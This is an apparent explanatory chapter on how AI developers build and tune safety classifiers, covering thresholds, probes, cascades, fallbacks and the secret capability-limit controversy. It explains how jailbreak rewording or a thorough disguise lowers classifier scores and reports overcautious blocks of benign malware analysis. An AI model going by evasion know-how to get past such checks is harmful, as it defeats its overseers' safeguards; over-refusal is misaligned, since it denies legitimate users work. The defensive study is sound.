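A block on Fable 5 hinders only attackers who have no substitute. If three other models can find a software flaw, attackers can use one of those, and the block mainly stops the software's owner from fixing it. But the block may keep criminals from finding the flaw at all if only Fable 5 can find it. Moonshot used similar reasoning when it kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score below that of another open model.

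Anthropic also cites a long-standing view among security professionals that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws does more good than harm, because defenders learn what to fix. Attackers benefit too, since they can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or the patch. Anthropic therefore allowed finding many flaws but blocked turning them into exploits.

A line based on what other models can already do moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. If every developer measures its release against what is already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify, even though the total help available to attackers grows. The rule is also hard to build into a classifier. "Check this code for security problems" is the same request whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that would take an expert months to find. How hard the flaw is to find becomes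 apparent only once the model has started to find something, and even then the classifier would have to estimate whether another model could have done the same.

Opus 5, released later in July, used a simpler line. Its classifier lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that most software buyers receive. Developers usually have the source code of their own products, whereas attackers often have only the binary. The classifier can also usually detect which kind of file the user has supplied.

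This line lets through some attackers and blocks some defenders. Attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, while a hospital worried about a purchased device may have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries. In its tests on sampled traffic, Opus 5 blocked far fewer defensive searches than Fable 5 but only slightly fewer searches of binaries. The two models' coverage of the harmful categories was almost the same.

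In September, Anthropic extended the more permissive rule from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, so Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits is probably not the only reason for the rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public could now use Fable 5.1 to find flaws, although the underlying model had the strongest cyber abilities of any the company had released. Requests for exploit writing, penetration testing and searches of binaries still went to an Opus model. The protection for Fable 5.1 therefore depends heavily on the classifier's ability to distinguish requests to find a flaw from requests to exploit one.

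### What the safety margin absorbs

The low-risk category overlaps considerably with the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic gives a second reason for the margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the line, so if the margin is wide, what they release is likely to be harmless.

Three of the invented requests from the earlier table illustrate this. Suppose someone finds a way of rewording requests that lowers every score by 0.10.

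| Request | Original score | Reworded score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the login-page bug | 0.35 | 0.25 | Already allowed | Gets through |
| Write the exploit | 0.55 | 0.45 | Gets through | Still blocked |
| Write ransomware | 0.95 | 0.85 | Still blocked | Still blocked |

The trick yields an exploit under the higher threshold, but under the lower one it yields help with a bug, which the developer would have preferred to allow anyway. In general, a request with score *s* gets past a threshold *t* only if the rewording lowers its score by at least *s* − *t*, so a lower threshold means every harmful request needs a larger reduction.

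Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin of harmless requests that are also blocked, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which obtain one specific kind of dangerous help, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. The company considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June minor. If so, the number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of the danger, since a wider margin gives people more harmless material to unlock.

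The argument holds only if disguises lower scores gradually. A disguise that made a ransomware request look like a question about holiday photos might take its score from 0.95 to nearly zero, and no tolerable margin would be wide enough to catch it. The margin protects well against small errors and slight rewordings, but the classifier itself has to recognise a thorough disguise.

A classifier with a safety margin also blocks some harmless requests. When Anthropic trained an improved classifier in June to stop a reported bypass, the new version also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

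### Redrawing the line in biology

At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic did not have a narrower one ready and estimated that waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and accountants therefore got Fable 5 sooner, but people who asked about a blood test got answers from a weaker model.

Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for the August update. They described harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

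The new rules mostly benefited everyday users, who could now ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Doctors and nurses could also ask more clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked on Fable 5, and Opus 5 answered them instead. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Research requests stayed blocked, so they made up at most about 15% of the original fallbacks in those tests. The old classifier had mostly been stopping people with ordinary questions. But researchers' real demand for the model may have been larger than this suggests, because a virologist who keeps getting the weaker model has little reason to keep asking.

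The update worked so well because a question about a child's fever looks very different from a question about modifying a virus. More detailed rules and more examples can teach a classifier that difference, but they help much less in telling a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and their questions about growing it may be exactly the ones an attacker would ask.

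### Fewer blocks, for different reasons

Anthropic has continued to reduce blocking. It expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocking fell further with Fable 5.2 in November, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The two cybersecurity figures don't cover quite the same traffic, because the second also includes Anthropic's chat and office products. If they did, about 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4).

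Blocks can fall because the classifier has become more accurate, or because the developer has narrowed the safety margin or changed the rules. Part of the September reduction came from a rule change that stopped restricting searches of source code for flaws. Such a change may be sensible, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at recognising what is still restricted. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

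Even after these changes, Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research.

### Identical requests from different people

In its post on its four categories, Anthropic says that context separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request often doesn't include either piece of information.

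Suppose 1,000 people send the same message asking for a working exploit for a flaw, and 990 are testers with their clients' permission while 10 are intruders. A classifier that reads only the text has to give all 1,000 messages the same score, so it either blocks the 990 testers along with the intruders or helps the 10 intruders. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give every message a score of 0.01, which is the correct probability that the sender is an intruder but doesn't identify which senders are.

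The Bayes error is the error that remains even when a classifier makes the best possible use of the available information. More training examples, a larger classifier or a better-written constitution cannot reduce it. The developer can only choose whether to miss more harmful requests or block more honest ones. By the earlier rule for setting a threshold, a probability of 0.01 justifies blocking if a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A developer could easily conclude that a miss is that harmful when a request might help someone build a biological weapon. The 990 honest people would then lose access even though the classifier was working as intended.

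The limit is strict only when two conversations are identical throughout. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can distinguish a user who asks "How do I read the messages on this phone?" after mentioning that they forgot their own passcode from one who asks it after complaining about a partner's secrecy. *HaloGuard 1.0*'s paired examples should also help here, because they train a classifier to respond to signs of intent instead of alarming vocabulary.

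But users can fake signs that a request is legitimate. A tester might paste in a letter of permission from the client, and an intruder could invent one in a minute. If the classifier were trained to lower its score for such letters, many users would soon start including them. The source-code rule is somewhat harder to exploit because, for private software at least, a user has to have the code and can't merely claim to. Most requests have no equivalent check, so the safest policy is for the classifier to give little weight to unverified statements of purpose, although this is hard on people who are telling the truth.

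The missing information has to come from outside the conversation. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic removes some of Opus 5's blocks for people who look for security flaws professionally, and businesses can also apply to have the blocks on penetration testing removed. A similar programme covers the life sciences. In the example of the 1,000 requests, a check that admitted 900 of the 990 testers and none of the intruders would reduce the number of testers blocked from 990 to 90.

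Vetting can also go wrong, by admitting a dishonest employee of an approved company or excluding an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them. Access can depend on nationality too. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

A developer can also restrict the task instead of checking the person. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security without joining the cyber programme. The product scans code for flaws and tracks whether customers have fixed them. Customers get the stronger model's help finding flaws but cannot ask it for whatever they like, so Anthropic has less need to know their intentions.

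## How does a classifier judge an exchange while the model is answering?

Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still writing it. If a classifier checked only the finished answer, the user would already have read everything it was supposed to block. Holding the answer back until the check was finished would avoid this, but users would wait much longer for the first word. A classifier therefore has to judge partly written answers and use little compute to do it.

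In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for judging an exchange while the model is answering. It used two separate classifiers and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. A method they published a year later relies mostly on calculations the main model has already made, and adds about 1%.

### Checking the request first

The simplest design is an input classifier, which reads the request before the main model starts to answer. Sharma and colleagues placed each request inside a template that described the task, and their classifier judged the request by predicting the next token. If the classifier blocks the request, the main model writes nothing.

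An input classifier has to predict what the answer will contain. Suppose someone asks the supermarket's recipe assistant, which is not allowed to review films, for "something good for Friday night". The reply might recommend a curry or a thriller. Blocking the request would deny a recipe to people who want one, and allowing it might let a film review through.

An output classifier reads the model's answer, so it does not have to predict from the request what the model will say. When Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of recorded attacks, adding an input classifier cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

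### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier in the 2025 system rescores the answer at every token and can stop it. It is a language model with an extra layer that uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The classifier keeps its earlier calculations in memory, so each new token requires only one more step.

A classifier designed for finished text has to do much more work to check an answer as the model writes it. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an openly released guard model that comes in an ordinary and a streaming version. To compare how much computation each needs, the researchers had the ordinary version reread the answer from the beginning after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token answer, the ordinary version reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pieces of 32 tokens, or 1,760 tokens in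 total, while the streaming version reads each of the 320 tokens once.

Training a classifier to score unfinished answers is difficult because each training example normally has one label for the whole answer. Suppose the recipe assistant gives a recipe for lasagne and then reviews a film. The whole answer is labelled "restricted", even though the recipe is allowed.

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to predict the final label from every position, including the first line of the recipe. They measured its error with cross-entropy, which is −ln(*p*) when the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is harmless, where *p* is the classifier's score. A confident wrong score therefore produces a very large error.

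During training, they replaced the score at each position with the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in use, since it cannot take back a decision to stop. It also heavily penalizes an early false alarm in a harmless answer, because the high score counts as an error at every later position. They phased this in gradually because only the highest-scoring token then provides a training signal, which can make training unstable.

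Zhao and colleagues instead looked for the token at which an answer becomes harmful. They cut each answer off after every token and had several language models complete it. If at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial, they flagged the opening. Another model then judged the opening alone, because language models sometimes add harmful endings to harmless openings. They marked the harmful part as starting at the first token where the opening failed both tests, and counted everything before it as safe.

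The resulting classifier usually flagged harmful content fairly quickly. People had marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and in about 86% of these the classifier's first flag fell in that sentence. It was slower when the text included the main model's rambling preliminary reasoning, where it detected harmful content within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases. Judging partial text also lowered its accuracy by about two points on average across the benchmarks, compared with the ordinary version.

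The rest of the system has to act on the score promptly. When Sharma and colleagues tested an early version, a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had completely defeated the safeguards.

Running two extra language models as classifiers on each conversation added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both classifiers were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues based the estimate on the cost per token for a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assumed an efficient implementation.

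### Reading the answer with its question

Some answers look harmless unless you read them with the question. Suppose a customer asks the recipe assistant, "Is Midnight Harvest any good?", which could be about a brand of coffee. The assistant replies, "Yes, but it's about twenty minutes too long," which might be about roasting a chicken. The exchange is clearly a film review only when you read both parts together, so separate input and output classifiers could both miss it.

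Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. It first scores the request alone, then rescores the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives. Their ordinary input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too, so they did not need a new kind of training.

Context can also show that an answer is harmless. "Kill the parent first, then the children" is alarming on its own, but it is ordinary advice if the question was about programs running on a computer.

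In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the separate pair. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to read every answer. The old output classifier had been especially small.

### A quick check for everyone and a careful one for a few

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. In a cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier for a decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this second step to referring a request to a manager. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, the system uses some extra computation but the user sees no refusal, so the developer can set the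 first threshold very low.

A miss at the first stage is more serious, because the larger classifier never receives the exchange. If the first stage passed on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections, which meant it passed on about 10% of traffic.

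The cost is easy to work out. Let *c* be the cost of the first stage as a fraction of the second, and let *r* be the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. Then

cost of the cascade ÷ cost of running the second stage on everything = *c* + *r*.

Cunningham and colleagues' small first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounted for 77% of this (0.33 ÷ 0.43) because it ran on every exchange. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little, since the total would still be 0.33 if it passed on none.

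The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Most of this reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of about three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple sum predicts (1 ÷ 0.43).

### Reusing the main model's calculations

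An external classifier has to process the whole conversation itself, although the main model has already done so. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. The model normally uses them to produce the next token and then discards them. A linear probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

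The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training determines *W* and *b*. The total *z*ₜ is called a logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 means about 0.95, and a logit of −3 means about 0.05.

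Suppose a model had only two activations, with values 2 and −1, and the probe's weights were 1.5 and 0.5 with a constant of −1. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

A real probe does the same with many more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

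A weighted sum of the main model's activations can compete with a separate language model because the main model has already done the difficult processing of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one. It worked best with activations from every layer. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

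A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because another model's activations have different meanings. The developer has to train a new probe for each new model, while an external classifier needs only the text.

### Smoothing out single alarming words

A probe that gives a new score at every token has many chances to be wrong. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single wrong score could stop a harmless reply.

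Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the logit over the latest 16 tokens during training:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 of these tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The token with the high logit would give a probability above 0.999 on its own, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04. If the text is harmful, the logits should stay high for many tokens and raise the average.

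A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Much longer windows made the probe worse, probably because they diluted short harmful passages. In use, the researchers replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which averages the newest logit with the previous average using fixed weights, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard uses a simpler method to keep a single abnormal score from triggering a flag. It flags an answer only when it rates two tokens in a row as harmful.

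### Harmless openings and harmful endings

Using one label for a whole exchange causes problems for probes too. Suppose two conversations begin with the same lasagne recipe, but one continues with side dishes and has the label 0, while the other continues with a film review and has the label 1. If every position counts equally in training, the probe minimizes its error by giving the recipe a score of 0.5. That is a bad score, because nothing in the recipe is restricted and the probe has no access to the text that follows.

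Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving the positions different weights:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × cross-entropy(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ))

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / τ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The second formula is a softmax, which gives most of the weight to the positions with the highest logits and makes the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on those positions.

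The effect is easiest to see if each conversation has only two positions, the recipe and the ending. The logits in this example are invented.

| Conversation | Label | Logit for recipe | Logit for ending | Loss, equal weights | Loss, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, then film review | 1 | −4 | 3 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Recipe, then side dishes | 0 | −4 | 3 | 1.53 | 3.05 |

In the first conversation, the probe gives the recipe a low score and the review a high score, as the developer wants. Equal weights penalize it heavily for the low score, while softmax weights hardly penalize it. In the second conversation, the high score for the side dishes is a false alarm, and softmax weights double the penalty. This is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

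Giving every position a low score does not remove the penalty. If the film review had a logit of −2 instead of 3, it would still score higher than the recipe and get 88% of the weight. Training would then mainly raise the review's score and barely change the recipe's.

Smoothing and softmax weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both. The combination also beat the 2025 system's method, which gave each position the highest score so far.

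### Combining the probe with an external classifier

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange as the main model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose a student asks how to store cleaning products safely, and the probe gives the exchange a logit of 1.2. That is high enough to send it to the external classifier, which gives it −2.0. The final logit is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × (−2.0) = 0.66 − 0.90 = −0.24, or a probability of 0.44. If the developer blocks anything above 0.5, the student gets the answer. If the external classifier had given the exchange 1.5, the final logit would have been about 1.34, or a probability of 0.79, and the system would have blocked it.

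The probe's score still counts toward the final decision after the exchange passes to the external classifier, so a mildly reassuring score from that classifier may not be enough to prevent blocking. For example, if the probe's logit is 1.2 and the blocking threshold is 0.5, the external classifier's logit must be below about −1.47 for the answer to go through.

Combining classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Adding the probe to an external classifier made the system much harder to defeat, whereas combining two external classifiers helped only a little. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they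 are. But for the probe and the external classifier, equal weights worked almost as well as the chosen weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The probe also solved the problem of high compute use. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier. The probe itself used almost no compute, so the total was about 5.5% of what running the external classifier on every exchange would take. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 43%, and Cunningham and colleagues found the same ratio in their own comparison.

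| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% for the 2025 system was relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

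### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the subject of a message instead of looking for signs of harm. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether each message is about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a specially trained reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

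A nurse's question about potassium would probably go to OpenAI's second stage, because it is about biology. In Anthropic's system, the probe should give the same question a low score, and it should go no further. A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic filter may be less likely to miss a harmful request. But it also passes on many harmless ones, and the computation it needs depends on what people talk about. *r* would be small among users who mostly want recipes and holiday plans, but it could be close to 1 at a hospital or a security company, where the cascade would save almost no computation.

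The reasoning model in the second stage takes a lot of compute. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose which content it should assess, according to the company's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a similar model released openly in October 2025. OpenAI sometimes also lets the main model keep answering while the assessment runs. This spares users the wait, but they may read part of a harmful answer before the system intervenes.

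With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the main model's activations as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm that the second check corrects delays the answer briefly.

OpenAI uses the pausing system for higher-risk cases, but it also uses activation classifiers in the topic filter for all conversations. The filter also includes an updated version of the older topic classifier, and a flag from either type sends the message to the reasoning model. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Anthropic paired its probe with an external classifier for a similar reason.

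### A probe for open models

Companies that run open models can also use activations, because they have access to the whole network. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), openly released in November, adds an activation-based guard to the company's Qwen models without changing how they generate text. The guard scores the request before the answer begins, then scores the answer as the model writes it.

Anthropic's probe gives each activation a fixed weight. PGuard changes each layer's weight from one token to the next, because the most useful signs of harm may appear in different layers. Its simplest version judges every token separately. Two others keep a running record of earlier text, one through moving averages of different lengths and the other through a small recurrent network, which updates its memory after each token. The versions with memory recognised harmful answers better but needed more computation.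 An operator can also have an external reasoning model examine whatever PGuard flags.

On a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard increased the total time to serve a request by 0.82% to 2.26%. This is small, but far more than you would expect from a count of operations like the one for Anthropic's probe. PGuard does more calculation than a plain linear probe, and reading the activations can also cause delays. A server generates answers for many users at once, and if it has to wait for a safety score at the wrong moment, they all wait. Alibaba's researchers therefore designed PGuard around the software that schedules this work. An operator can save more time by having PGuard report a score only once every few tokens, although it may then flag a harmful passage slightly later.

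## What happens to a request once it is flagged?

Suppose a customer asks the supermarket's recipe assistant whether a new thriller is worth seeing, and the classifier flags the question. The assistant can refuse and explain that it only discusses food. The system can use a fallback, passing the question to an older chatbot that knows little about films. It can also make the assistant write a deliberately vague review, with or without telling the customer. Or the supermarket can switch off the classifier for people it has checked, such as the staff who run its film nights.

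A refusal gives away the least, but it leaves harmless users with nothing when the classifier makes a mistake. Anthropic has used all of these responses since launching Fable 5 in June 2026, although it stopped secretly weakening answers within two days.

### Where Fable's flagged requests go

Fable's classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user did not write can trigger a block. The topic determines what happens next. The current arrangements in the table come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

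| Topic | At launch, June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Building advanced AI | Fable gives a weakened answer without saying so | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer |

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The Opus models have their own safeguards, so they may block the request too. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, but the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

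Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and the code 200, which is the web's standard code for success. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the block as a finished answer.

Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are probably an exception, because having a weaker model answer does not solve the problem. Someone collecting text to train a competing model could make good use of Opus's reasoning too.

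Anthropic's cheaper models now work in a similar way. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model with cyber and anti-distillation safeguards. Riskier cyber requests to Sonnet 5.5 go to Sonnet 5, while those flagged on Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 or are refused, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, a Korean summary of the company's access rules.

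### How much risk the weaker model leaves

Anyone can already ask Opus 4.8, the weaker model, for help directly, so an attacker gains nothing from trying Fable if its classifier catches the request and sends it to Opus 4.8. The remaining risk comes from requests the classifier misses and from whatever Opus 4.8 can do with the ones it catches.

Let *c* be the share of restricted requests that the classifier catches, and let *w* be the weaker model's ability as a fraction of the stronger model's. Then

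remaining ability = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *w*.

With refusal, *w* is 0. The ExploitBench totals give a rough idea of *w* for hacking: 2 exploits for Opus 4.8, 99 for Opus 5 and 132 for Mythos 5. If a classifier caught 95% of exploit requests, refusal would leave 5% of Mythos 5's ability available, fallback to Opus 4.8 about 6%, and fallback to an unguarded Opus 5 about 76%. Benchmark exploits are a crude measure of harm, but the difference between the two fallbacks is large enough to explain why Anthropic moved biology requests to Opus 5 and kept cyber requests on Opus 4.8.

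Fallback also changes the best threshold. Under the earlier rule, the threshold is *B* / (*B* + *M*), where *B* is the harm from a wrongful block and *M* is the harm from a miss. With fallback, *B* is only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, and *M* is only the harm that the stronger model would add. Suppose refusing a harmless user does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, so the threshold without fallback is 0.01. If the weaker model gives harmless users 90% of the stronger model's value and enables 10% of the harm, *B* falls to 0.1 and *M* to 89.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.001.

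A developer using fallback can therefore justify flagging many more harmless requests than one using refusal. This fits what Anthropic did at launch, when it chose very broad biology safeguards and described fallback as a far better experience than a refusal. But even if each switch is only a small inconvenience, the inconvenience can add up, especially for people whose whole profession falls inside the flagged area.

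### When the weaker model catches up

The calculation depends on the weaker model staying weak. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the company's recent models on three tests of restricted abilities, with Opus 5.5 run without safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
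| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and restricted it to vetted users. By early October, Opus 5.5, which was available to the public, had greater underlying ability than Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. Sending flagged requests to a version of Opus 5.5 without safeguards would therefore have defeated the purpose of flagging them.

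Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 its own classifiers and left the older models as the fallback. This keeps the remaining risk roughly constant, but harmless users whose requests are flagged fall further behind the newest model with each release. In June, a programmer whose request Fable flagged by mistake got Anthropic's next-best model. By November, a Fable 5.2 user in the same situation got Opus 4.8, which two newer Opus models had overtaken. A developer has to accept this growing gap, move to a stronger fallback and accept more risk, or flag fewer harmless requests.

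### When a long task changes models

Switching a chatbot to a weaker model for one question causes little trouble. Switching is more disruptive for an agent that works for hours, because it may read hundreds of files, and any of them could trigger a switch. The weaker model then has to continue work that it might not have been able to start.

Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Anthropic gave Fable zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. On other tests, it let an Opus model finish the task. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the gap on a test of scientific computing was only 0.7 points. These scores are averages over many tasks, most of which are unaffected,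 while a few fail completely.

A change of model is also awkward for scientists, who need to know which model produced a result. The consultancy IntuitionLabs advises research teams to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis with important consequences.

Risk is also harder to estimate for long tasks. Anthropic reruns the blocked request on the weaker model, Opus 4.8, in the same conversation, so Opus may have access to Fable's earlier work. Tests of Opus 4.8 alone could underestimate what the two models can produce together. A developer could check this by testing the whole system on tasks where the model changes partway through.

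### The limit users could not see

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify users of fallbacks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The announcement did not mention a fourth restriction, on requests about building advanced AI, which appeared in the system card, a 319-page safety document.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage. Fable would keep answering requests about tasks such as designing AI chips or training a model across many computers, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were. It said it could do this by changing the prompt before it reached the model, adding a steering vector to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of extra parameters. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

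Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Keeping the restriction secret has a practical advantage, because a determined user who sees a block knows to try again.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A researcher who receives a quietly weakened answer may conclude that the idea was bad or the model incapable, whereas a notice would let them complain, rephrase the question or use another model. Anthropic would also get fewer reports of false positives, because users would not know their requests had been flagged.

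The policy drew immediate criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Lambert calling it "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

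On 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. By 11 June, Lambert had added a note to his article welcoming the change, though he thought it had not fully restored trust.

Disclosure did not resolve every objection. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, a nonprofit research group, argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. In a follow-up by Fortune (2026), he proposed the opposite rule: the leading laboratory would stop using its top model for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to write competing programs on Windows.

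The dispute is about both the classifier's accuracy and who decides which kinds of requests to restrict. The developer and the public both want a classifier to catch dangerous requests about biological weapons. When the restricted requests are about AI development, the developer also benefits commercially if a competitor gets a worse answer, so outsiders have more reason to ask who chose the restrictions.

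### Who bears the errors

Security researchers had already run into Anthropic's classifiers on the Opus models that came before Fable. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that, around the end of May, Claude Code refused to discuss a piece of malware when the newsletter's author asked how it stole login details. The malware targeted Claude Code itself.

Anthropic's July categories would call this work benign, since the author wanted to know what the malware did. In October, however, the company listed malware analysis among the jobs its classifiers may interrupt for ordinary users. Classifiers can keep interrupting a task long after a written rule allows it, because they do not yet apply the rule reliably.

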